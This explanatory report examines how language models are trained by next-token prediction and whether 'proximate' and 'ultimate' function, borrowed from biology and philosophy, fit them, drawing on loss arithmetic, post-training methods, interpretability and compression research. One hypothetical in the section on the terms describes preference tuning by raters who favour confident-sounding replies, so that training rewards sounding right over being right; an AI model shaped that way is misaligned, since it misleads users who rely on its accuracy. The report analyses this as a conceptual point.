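# Proximate and Ultimate Functions of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models

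## How language models are trained, and the question this raises

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first train the network only on this task, called next-token prediction, using trillions of words from web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other sources. Besides continuing a text in a plausible style, the resulting models can answer questions about chemistry, translate between languages and write working programs. Some philosophers call token prediction a model's proximate function, and the wider tasks that people want it to achieve through prediction its ultimate functions. Whether those terms fit depends partly on how the training works.

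### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is often a whole word, and sometimes a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before training, developers fix a vocabulary of tokens and give each one a number. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which the word "induction" is number 14355 (Pietsch, *Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Current vocabularies are larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six openly released models, five of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model, designed for phones, has only 64,256, so it splits the same text into more tokens.

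Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A single run of the network produces only this distribution. To write a sentence, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The program need not always pick the most probable token, and Pietsch observes that occasionally picking a less probable one produces the most human-like texts.

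Training uses existing text, so the correct answer is always known because it is the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, a token given probability 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

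In this example, the model has received the first word of the sentence "Paris is in France." and must predict the rest. The probabilities are invented.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| is | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| in | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| France | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The losses on the four tokens add up to 7 bits, so the average loss on this sentence is 7/4, or 1.75 bits per token. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/128, the model's probability for the whole continuation, and the negative base-2 logarithm of 1/128 is also 7. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the real text. A model that gave "France" one chance in 1,024 would have a loss of 10 bits on that token alone.

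Pietsch writes the loss on a single token as the general cross-entropy L = −Σ p(i) log q(i). The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, q(i) is the model's probability for token i, and p(i) is the actual distribution in the training text. Since p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others, the sum reduces to −log q for that token, which is the loss in the table.

Training lowers the loss by using gradient descent to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch of text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has about 379 billion parameters, and its pre-training took 450,000 such steps over 15.1 trillion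 tokens, or about 34 million tokens per step.

With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next. "France" had probability 1/2, so its slope is −1/2. If "Texas" had probability 1/10, its slope is +1/10. The training step therefore pushes the score of "France" up and the score of "Texas" down, one fifth as hard. To do this, the program works backward from these slopes through the layers and calculates a slope for every parameter that contributed to the scores. Facts about geography affect this calculation only through the word that came next in the text.

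Loss depends on the text as well as the model, so a lower loss on different text does not prove that a model is more capable. Near the end of the first phase of pre-training, the loss of the largest K2 model averaged 0.88. *K2-Horizon* gives no unit, but if the team used natural logarithms, as training software usually does, this is about 1.27 bits, the loss on a token to which the model assigned probability 0.41. The team then changed the mixture of texts, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps, although the model started the new phase with the parameters it had at the end of the first.

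### From base model to assistant

Developers call this first stage pre-training and its product a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token on a large body of text. Pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language, according to *K2-Horizon*, and uses most of the computing power. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says "A base model does not answer you". Given a question, a base model may well continue with four more, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, usually through some combination of three methods.

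In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to a large set of instructions, and the model trains on the pairs. Only the training text changes; the objective is still the next-token loss, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) makes explicit for one family of open models.

Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers to adjust a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (described step by step in *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), people rank a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers with high reward-model scores become more probable. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

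In reinforcement learning on checked answers, a program replaces the judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code several times, the program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. No existing text supplies the right next token, and the objective is to produce a result that passes the check. The K2 team used roughly this method to train five copies of its largest model on different kinds of task, then merged their parameters into a single model and finished with another round of instruction tuning.

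Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every training stage of an open model with 32 billion parameters and released the data. The model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. To turn it into a reasoning model, the team used about 2.25 million examples for instruction tuning. They then built 200,000 preference pairs without human judges, treating a strong model's answer as the better one and a weak model's answer as the worse one. The last stage used about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, a program scored right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. For general chat, where no such check exists, another language model gave the score.

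The later stages improved some abilities far more than others. Between the end of instruction tuning and the end of an extended run of reinforcement learning, the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 78.1. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, rose only from 85.3 to 86.4, which fits the K2 team's view that knowledge comes mainly from pre-training. The training objective also mattered when the texts were the same. When Ettinger and colleagues further trained a smaller, instruction-tuned development version to imitate the strong model's answers, its average score over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired those answers with worse ones and used preference tuning, the average rose to 72.9.

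The line between a base model and an assistant has become less clear than these definitions suggest. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pre-training data are synthetic. The team also added a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training. This stage uses the same next-token objective, but its data include instructions and records of AI agents at work. The K2 report therefore warns that models from this stage have an advantage over other base models. Ettinger and colleagues also included instructions and worked reasoning in their mid-training data. So if a recent base model shows some ability, next-token prediction produced it, but possibly from text that someone prepared specifically to teach it.

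Companies with the strongest models publish less about how they train them. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes the same sequence in a few lines. The company pre-trained the model on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trained it to make it an assistant whose behavior fits Anthropic's published statement of values.

### Looking inside a model

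Test scores measure only a model's outputs. To learn how the model produces them, researchers study its activations, the numbers that the network computes layer by layer between input and output. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from the activations, such as whether a statement in the input is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing. Many probes can also reach the same accuracy while reading different directions in the activations, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the accuracy does not show which of these directions, if any, the model relies on.

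To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers need to intervene on its activations. They change an activation, often by swapping in the corresponding one from a different input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. The results of probes and interventions can differ in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from certain activations, yet swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model's judgments of true and false statements. Many of the features that a probe weighted heavily seemed to have little to do with the model's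 answer, while a smaller group influenced both the probe's result and the answer. Interventions are also limited, because they can show that an activation matters without showing what information it carries.

### What the objective leaves out

The loss formula contains tokens and probabilities but no term for truth, physics or history. Yet after the first stage of pre-training, before the team added collections of instructions and worked reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 71.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing among four options would give 25. The finished base model scored 84.0 on the exam's social science questions, 78.3 on the humanities and 70.8 on science and mathematics.

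Some of this could be recall of facts that the training text states outright. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) reviews cases that are harder to explain that way. In one, a text describes a chest that holds only an old key, and then someone picks up the key. A language model can rule out "you remove an apple from the chest" as a continuation, though no sentence states that the chest is empty. Nolfi argues that models acquire such skills indirectly, because accurate prediction requires understanding the preceding text. Part of the prediction loss is unavoidable, and the rest falls only as the model's probabilities approach those of the process that produced the text.

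Nolfi compares this with evolution, where walking and flying arose as side effects of replication, and with a robot hand that acquired general manipulation skills while learning to solve a Rubik's cube. These comparisons make the idea credible but do not show that it holds for any particular skill of a language model. Nolfi also accepts that training is less likely to produce a skill when its link to the rewarded task is more indirect.

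The general claim is that training can produce capacities that the objective does not specify. This raises three questions. The first is whether it happens at all, since a model might pass an exam using memorized passages and superficial rules about which answers tend to be right. The second is how, if it does happen, adjustments that reward one token at a time could build anything as general as a running record of what is in a chest. The third is whether such a capacity is what the model is *for*, since pre-training on the open web also leaves a model able to continue a conspiracy theory in a convincing tone, and the loss rewards this as much as knowing where Paris is.

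## What "proximate" and "ultimate" function mean

Biologists have long used "proximate" and "ultimate" to distinguish two kinds of causes when explaining a trait. Philosophers who write about language models apply the words to functions instead, which can reverse the labels. The pressure to predict text is an ultimate cause of what a model can do in the biologists' sense, but prediction is the model's proximate function in the philosophers' sense.

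### Two kinds of cause in biology

The distinction became standard through the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). Other biologists had drawn it earlier, as Laland, Sterelny and colleagues note in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011). A proximate cause acts on the organism now, as when shortening days affect the hormones in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause lies in the past and explains why the organism has the trait, usually by natural selection.

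Mayr asked why a warbler left its summer home in New Hampshire in autumn. The proximate causes were that the days grew shorter, its body became ready for the journey, and a drop in temperature set it off. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects, which are scarce in a New England winter, and that birds with an inherited tendency to leave therefore survived more often and passed the tendency on. Both explanations can be true, and Mayr thought many heated arguments in biology arose because each side had given a different kind of answer to the same question.

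Mayr also described the difference in terms of a code. Physiologists study how a living organism decodes the information in its DNA, while evolutionary biologists study how that code changes from one generation to the next. In a later interview, he counted the bird's genetic program for migration among the ultimate causes, even though the program is present in the living bird.

Two years after Mayr's paper, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behavior, divided the field into four problems in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963). Applied to the warbler, they are:

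- Causation: what makes the bird set off on a particular night?
- Ontogeny: how did the bird come to respond in this way as it grew up, and how much of the response did it learn?
- Survival value: how does leaving help the bird survive and reproduce?
- Evolution: how did migration arise among ancestors that did not migrate?

Biologists usually class causation and ontogeny as proximate, and survival value and evolution as ultimate. "Ultimate" therefore covers both a trait's benefit and its history, which Tinbergen lists separately. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends giving up the term "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous. Mayr mainly contrasted immediate causes with historical ones, but many evolutionary biologists use the same pair of terms to contrast a trait's mechanism with its adaptive function.

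The main criticism, raised by Laland and colleagues, is that development and evolution influence each other. Migration is an unusually simple case because birds respond to the seasons but don't affect them. The peacock's tail, by contrast, evolved because peahens preferred males with such tails. The peahens' choices were the source of selection, but they also have proximate causes, including each peahen's experience as she grew up, and the preference itself evolved along with the tail. Similarly, earthworms change the soil by burrowing, and the changed soil then affects which worms survive, including through selection on the organs that regulate their water balance. In such cases, explaining why a trait evolved requires mechanisms that Mayr's scheme classes as proximate.

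Some philosophers defend a weaker form of the distinction. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* defends a "lean version", which separates questions about mechanisms from questions about evolution without implying that development has no part in evolution. The dispute has lasted more than sixty years, and Shan (2024), in *The Debate over Proximate and Ultimate Causation in Biology*, describes critics who would drop the distinction altogether. The lean version requires only that how something works and how it came to exist are separate questions, which is enough for comparing Mayr's terms with those used for language models.

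### Functions and by-products

A cause explains why a trait is there, while a function is what the trait does or is for. Philosophers have two main accounts of function, and the heart is the usual example for both.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects account of function, now the dominant one. It defines a part's function as the effect that explains why selection or learning kept that part. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, so their function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but the sound did not help those animals survive. It is a by-product, which means it came with a selected trait but was not selected for its own effects.

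On this account, a part can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart in cardiac arrest pumps no blood, but pumping is still its function, which is why doctors can say that something has gone wrong with it. The relevant history can also be an individual's own learning, if learning keeps a habit or a brain connection because of what it does.

Robert Cummins proposed the other main account in *Functional Analysis* (1975). A part's causal-role function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, whatever the part's history. This function depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. The heart's pumping has a causal-role function in explaining how the body circulates blood. The sound the heart makes has one in explaining how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a damaged valve, although the sound is a by-product on the selected-effects account.

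Neither account requires anyone to have intended anything. People's intentions also matter for tools. A manufacturer makes a screwdriver to turn screws, but someone may buy it only to open paint cans. The buyer's purpose is real, but it did not shape the screwdriver. Language models have a training history, parts that contribute to capacities, and developers and users with their own purposes, so the question of what a model is for can have several answers.

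### The terms applied to language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière brought the terms "proximate" and "ultimate" function into the debate in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether anything inside a model that learned only from text can be about things outside text, such as dogs or uranium, or whether only human readers supply that connection. Their answer depends partly on whether models have world-involving functions, functions whose success depends on how the world is and not only on patterns in text.

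Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the proximate function of a language model is "plainly next-token prediction", and that success depends only on whether the model predicts the correct tokens reliably enough. Ultimate functions are the "broader, more abstract goals that the model is tasked with achieving" through this prediction. Their examples are producing text that describes real situations accurately and solving problems with information about the real world. They say that such functions can be world-involving in principle, and they argue separately that some models have them.

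Both definitions are worded the same in the first preprint, from April 2023, and in the June 2025 revision. The journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) in February 2026. After publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarized their argument for the Brains Blog without using the words "proximate" and "ultimate". They wrote instead that evolution, learning or training must have selected an internal state because the information it carries was useful.

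The definitions leave open what gives a model an ultimate function. "Tasked with" suggests that people do, by setting the model a goal. But the argument is based on training, and the 2025 revision also attributes an "ultimate functional role" to internal states that training selected. The goal people set and the effect training selects can differ. Suppose a company wants accurate answers and pays people to rank a model's replies, but the rankers cannot check the facts and prefer replies that sound confident. Training then favors confident-sounding replies. Accuracy is still the ultimate function if that means the goal people set, but it may not be a function of the model at all if that means a selected effect.

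The definition of the proximate function also fits some stages of training better than others. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, but there is no correct next token to compare them with. "Prediction" then describes only the form of the model's output, because individual tokens can no longer be marked right or wrong.

Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, takes the two terms from the 2023 preprint but uses them differently. Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, defines intuition as understanding that does not involve explicit reasoning, and suggests that next-token prediction as a proximate function "may give rise to" intuition as an ultimate function. Intuition would then be a result of training on prediction, and nobody needs to have set it as a task, so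 it does not clearly meet the definition of an ultimate function as a goal that the model is tasked with. It is closer to what is usually called a capacity, something a model can reliably do whether or not anyone trained it to.

Nolfi calls next-word prediction the "proximal objective" of training but has no matching term for the skills that models acquire while learning to predict. In the selected-effects sense, flight is a function of wings, because it helped animals survive and reproduce and selection kept wings for that reason. Flight is therefore not a by-product like the sound of the heart, although Nolfi calls it a side effect of replication. Likewise, a skill that survives training because it improves prediction is not a by-product, even if no developer thought of it.

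### One sentence in every sense

For example, a user gives a model the words "The capital of Italy is", and the model continues with "Rome".

Nolfi gives "the capital of Italy is Rome" as an example of a statement found in training text, and finds it unsurprising that models learn such facts. Suppose that early in training a model is trained on this sentence and gives "Rome" a probability of 1/16, so its loss on that token is 4 bits. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make "Rome" more likely. Other texts, such as a news report about the Italian government in Rome, have similar effects. Later the model gives "Rome" a probability of 1/2 in the same place, and the loss is 1 bit. By then, some set of connections in the network, which researchers call a circuit, raises the score of "Rome" in response to the words about Italy and its capital.

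The table applies the different uses of the words to this case.

| Whose terms | Proximate | Ultimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mayr | The circuit now raising the score of "Rome" | The past training that produced the circuit because it lowered the loss |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Predicting the token after "is" | Stating correctly which city is the capital |
| Sun | Predicting the token after "is" | Intuition, if the answer draws on understanding without explicit reasoning |
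| Nolfi | Predicting the next word, the "proximal objective" | No matching term; knowledge of the capital is an indirect result |

The example fits Sun's use least well, because a model could complete this sentence from memory, and Sun's idea is that intuition comes from a vast number of sentences together rather than from any single one.

If training counts as a form of selection, the circuit's selected-effect function is at least to make "Rome" more probable where "Rome" comes next. It is a further question whether its function is also to carry the information that Rome is the capital. Its causal-role function depends on the capacity under study. For answering geography questions, the function is to supply the name of the city, while for writing travel stories it may be to help keep the setting consistent.

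Suppose the circuit also leaves a pattern in the activations that a probe can use to tell that the text is about a European country, but no later layer uses the pattern and changing it does not affect the output. If the pattern never helped to lower the loss, it is a by-product, like the sound of the heart. An observer can learn something from it, but that is not why it is there.

### Why the uses conflict

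These writers all use "proximate" to mean near, but they measure from different places. Mayr starts with a trait and works backward through its causes. For the answer "Rome", the circuit's present activity is a near cause, and the training that built the circuit is a more distant one. Coelho Mollo and Millière start with what the model does and work forward to what it achieves by doing it. The model predicts a token, and by doing so tells someone the capital of Italy. The training loss is therefore ultimate in Mayr's scheme, while the task of prediction is proximate in theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* is closer to Mayr, since it treats token prediction as something that shaped the model, as evolution shaped people.

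Part of the conflict comes from using "prediction" to mean both the objective that training used to adjust the parameters and what the network does each time it runs. The objective is a historical cause of the circuit, which now helps produce each new prediction.

The order of means and ends also reverses between pre-training and use. During pre-training, knowing that Rome is the capital of Italy is useful only because it improves prediction, so knowledge is a means to a lower loss. When someone asks the finished model for Italy's capital, they want to know the answer and do not care how probable each token was, so prediction becomes a means to a correct answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction proximate because they follow this second order.

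Their order also fits later training that rewards true answers, because the model then earns the reward by choosing tokens. They apply the distinction to training as well as to use, but the order fits pre-training less well because the loss has no term for truth. The claim that base models have world-involving functions therefore needs a separate argument.

The two standards can give different results. Florence was the capital of Italy from 1865 to 1871, so if a base model receives the opening of an 1867 newspaper article, ending with "The capital of Italy is", the best prediction is probably "Florence". If a user pastes in that opening today to find out the present capital, "Florence" is the wrong answer. The model has performed its proximate function well but failed at the ultimate function the user had in mind. Conversely, if the original article misprinted the name, a model that wrote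 "Florence" would name the 1867 capital correctly but fail to predict the next token.

Mayr's scheme also fits language models imperfectly. Biologists usually treat what an animal learns during its life as part of its development, and therefore as proximate. Training resembles this kind of learning, so a biologist could class it as proximate too. But a network starts with no useful knowledge, and training gives it nearly everything that evolution and learning together give an animal. The only basis for classing the training loss as ultimate is the contrast that Haig attributes to Mayr, between immediate and historical causes.

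Laland and colleagues' criticism applies more to reinforcement learning than to ordinary pre-training. In pre-training, the developers fix the text beforehand, and nothing the model does changes it, much as a migrating bird does not change the seasons. In reinforcement learning, the model's current circuits produce the attempts that the checker scores, and those scores determine how the circuits change. This feedback is more like the peahens' choices. A full history of a reasoning model would therefore have to describe how the model worked at each stage, as well as what its developers rewarded.

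### Objective, mechanism, capacity and purpose

Using separate names for four things clears up much of the confusion. The training objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises, such as the next-token loss on "Rome" in the example. The mechanism is what happens inside the network when it runs, such as the circuit that raises the score of "Rome". A capacity is something the model can reliably do, such as name the capital of Italy. The purpose is what people want from the model, which for this user is to find out what the capital is.

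The same objective can produce different mechanisms. One network might learn only that "Rome" follows the exact phrase "The capital of Italy is". Another might use a representation of Italy that it also uses to answer where the Italian parliament meets. Both could have the same loss on this sentence, so we would have to test them on other sentences or examine their internals to tell them apart.

Different objectives can also lead to the same capacity. A model can learn to name the capital by predicting ordinary text or, later in training, from rankings that favor correct answers. So we can't tell from that ability alone which stage of training produced it.

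People can use the same model, with the same parameters, for different purposes, and what counts as success depends on the purpose. A student who asks for the capital of Italy wants "Rome". A novelist who asks for a line spoken by a character who is bad at geography may be happy with "Milan". People can also want a model to do something it can't. A travel company may want a model to report today's train delays, but without access to current information the model can only guess.

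From here on, "proximate function" means next-token prediction, and "ultimate function" means a broader task that people want a model to achieve through prediction, such as stating facts correctly. Calling a task an ultimate function does not imply that training selected anything for it. This report uses "selected-effect function" when making that claim. Intuition, Sun's example, is a capacity rather than an ultimate function unless someone wants the model to have it. For Mayr's distinction, this report keeps the terms "proximate cause" and "ultimate cause", so the training loss can be an ultimate cause of a circuit while prediction remains the model's proximate function.

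## Why predicting text well rewards knowledge of the world

The usual explanation of why next-token prediction teaches a model about the world is that what people write depends partly on how the world is, so a model that knows about the world can predict text better. The argument has four premises:

1. Text carries traces of the world.
2. A model that uses those traces has a lower loss than one that ignores them.
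3. Training finds ways to use them.
4. What training finds is general, and not only a store of memorized passages.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known example in a public talk with NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, in March 2023. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal, so the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that predicting such words more accurately requires more understanding of the text.

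*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a student interviewing a physics professor. The professor thinks silently before answering a question, and the transcript includes only the answer. To predict a new answer, a model would have to predict how the professor understood the question, what the professor knows, and how the professor would apply that knowledge. A model that could do this could reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

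Both examples describe what very accurate prediction would require, but a model can improve a good deal without reaching that accuracy. It can learn that the culprit in a detective novel is seldom the first suspect, or that physicists often begin with "Well, it depends." Whether training goes beyond these easy gains depends on how far each premise is true.

### Text as a record of the world and its writers

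Writers describe things they have seen, measured or heard about, so regularities in the world lead to regularities in text. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that centuries of writing and research have put an immense amount of knowledge into texts, which are therefore "tightly tethered to the world". In a talk that NVIDIA recounts in its *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever called text a projection of the world. For example, he said, a network that has never received an image can still answer that red is more like orange than like blue. He said visual information gets into text slowly, but a network can train on trillions of words, while a person hears about a billion in a lifetime.

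Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test challenges this optimism. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by cable, and a very intelligent octopus that knows no English listens in. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across the objects involved. *The Vector Grounding Problem* replies that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In the paper's own version of the test, the castaways never notice the change, and the only question is whether the octopus's messages mean anything, but the octopus could predict well whether or not they do.

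A more serious problem is that much text is wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have written. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution on this measure.

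When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 48.8% of pairs, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also stayed close to 50%. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. In one further experiment, however, the model shifted some probability from the false rule to the truth when the rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

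These results fit how the loss works. Random mistakes are hard to predict from the problem, while correct solutions follow a rule that a model can learn. A consistent false rule is just as learnable, so errors that follow one are no harder to predict than correct solutions. In Krestnikov's words, "models compress text, not reality". The models were small and the texts artificial, and real text usually offers more clues about its source. From these clues, a model can learn to continue a flat-earth pamphlet differently from an astronomy textbook. The premise should be that text carries traces of both the world and its writers' beliefs, and that prediction rewards a model for learning both.

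### Expected loss is entropy plus divergence

In the cross-entropy formula, let p(i) now be how often token i follows a given context across all text of the kind the model trains on, with q(i) still the model's probability for it. The expected loss then splits into two sums:

−Σ p(i) log q(i) = −Σ p(i) log p(i) + Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly and positive otherwise. Minimizing the expected loss therefore means minimizing the divergence, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*.

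For example, a ferry sails to Calais when the wind is from the north, which happens one day in four, and to Dover on all other days. The harbor log always records the wind before the destination. A model that has learned how often each port appears, but not that the wind matters, always gives "Dover" a probability of 3/4 and "Calais" 1/4. Its average loss on the destination is 3/4 × 0.42 + 1/4 × 2, or 0.81 bits. A model that has learned how the wind determines the destination has a loss of zero.

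The wind determines the destination, so the entropy here is zero and the first model's 0.81 bits are all divergence. The model could eliminate them by learning one fact about the ferry. If the log included neither the wind nor anything else connected with the destination, the same 0.81 bits would be entropy, and a model with complete information about the ferry would predict no better than one that used only the frequencies.

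The premise that using the traces lowers the loss is therefore close to a mathematical truth. If information in the context changes which token is likely, a model that uses it correctly has a lower expected loss than any model that ignores it. The difference is at least the mutual information between what is ignored and the next token, given the rest of the context. In the ferry example, this minimum is 0.81 bits.

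### Prediction as compression

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of what it encodes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how any good predictor can come close to this limit with arithmetic coding, which uses a model's probabilities to compress a file.

The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens, in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. In the sentence "Paris is in France.", the four predicted tokens had probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, so the interval shrinks to a width of 1/4, then 1/32, 1/64 and finally 1/128. Eight binary digits are enough to specify a number inside this interval, only one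 more than the 7 bits of loss on the sentence. To decompress the file, a program runs the same model, finds which token's part of the interval contains the number, and repeats this for each token.

A model with a lower loss on a text thus compresses it into a smaller file. Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data other than text. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, reached 58.5% on the images, and FLAC, an audio format, reached 30.3% on the speech. Some of what Chinchilla had learned was evidently useful for very different kinds of sequences. Much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia made the images larger.

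Language models that compress text better also seem to do better at more familiar tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a roughly linear relation between how well models compress text and how well they score on benchmarks. This is a correlation across models, so we can't use it to predict which skills a given reduction in loss will bring.

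### Stored facts and computed states

Knowledge can lower the loss in two ways. To continue "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", a model needs a fact that the context does not contain, so it must have stored that fact in its parameters during training. In a fair detective novel, the clues are already in the context, so the reader needs only general knowledge of how people behave and the ability to work out the answer.

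A shell game is a clearer example. A text describes three cups in a row, with a coin under the left one, and then twenty swaps, each of which exchanges two of the cups. It ends with "The coin is now under the", followed by "left", "middle" or "right". The swaps determine the answer, so its entropy given the context is zero. A model that can't follow them can do no better than give each position a probability of 1/3, and the resulting loss of 1.58 bits comes entirely from missing computation, not missing information.

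Standard information theory doesn't capture this difference because it sets no limit on how much a predictor can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines information for observers with limited computing time. Anything such an observer can't predict counts as random for that observer, even if the context determines it. The paper calls the structure that the observer can learn "epiplexity", and measures it by the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within the time limit.

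Finzi and colleagues apply this to an earlier version of Sutskever's example. A mystery writer may have chosen the murderer first and then written clues to fit. The reader has to work out the murderer from the clues, which may take a skill the writer never used. To test this, Finzi and colleagues generated texts from random tables of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. The model received part of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols. The program that generated the sequence had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. The model had to estimate the missing entries, and its final loss matched that of a predictor that uses the given entries and estimates the rest from the symbols so far.

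This supports the claim that prediction can teach a model to do something that the process behind the text does not. Prediction can also be too difficult. In another experiment, the model had to predict the result of a simple but chaotic rule with some bits of the starting state hidden. The computing power needed to minimize the loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the more extreme example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". It is easy to write such a text by multiplying two primes. To complete it, a model must factor the number, and there is no known fast way to do this on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. The ability to factor perfectly would lower the loss, but that is no reason to expect training to produce it.

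### Whether training finds small gains

Even an easy skill might reduce the average loss too little for training to produce it. Suppose a novel with four suspects is about to name the culprit. A model that can't tell who did it gives each suspect a probability of 1/4 and has a loss of 2 bits on the name. A model that gives the right suspect 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, which is 1.85 bits lower, a large reduction for one token. But if tokens like this occur only once in 10,000, the average loss falls by less than 0.0002 bits.

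Even this figure is somewhat generous, because it assumes that the model always ranks the right suspect first. If the model gives 90% probability to its top suspect, splits the rest equally among the others and is right nine times out of ten, its average loss on the name is 0.63 bits, and the overall loss falls by about 0.00014 bits.

One reason training can find a skill that barely changes the average loss is that it computes a slope for each token, and the slope on a badly predicted name is large. If the model gives the right suspect a probability of 1/4, the slope on that suspect's score is −3/4, compared with nearly zero for a token that the model already predicts almost perfectly. The largest K2 model trained on about 34 million tokens per step, so if one token in 10,000 were a badly predicted name like this, each step would include 3,400 of them. Many other tokens have large slopes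 because they are truly unpredictable, but their effects tend to cancel out over time, while tokens that need the same skill push the parameters in the same direction.

The model also does not have to acquire the skill all at once. If it learns to rule out a suspect who was abroad and so raises the probability of the right name from 25% to 30%, it already saves 0.26 bits on that token. A test that only counted right answers might give it no credit for this. (How such adjustments can build features that pay off only several tokens later is a further matter.)

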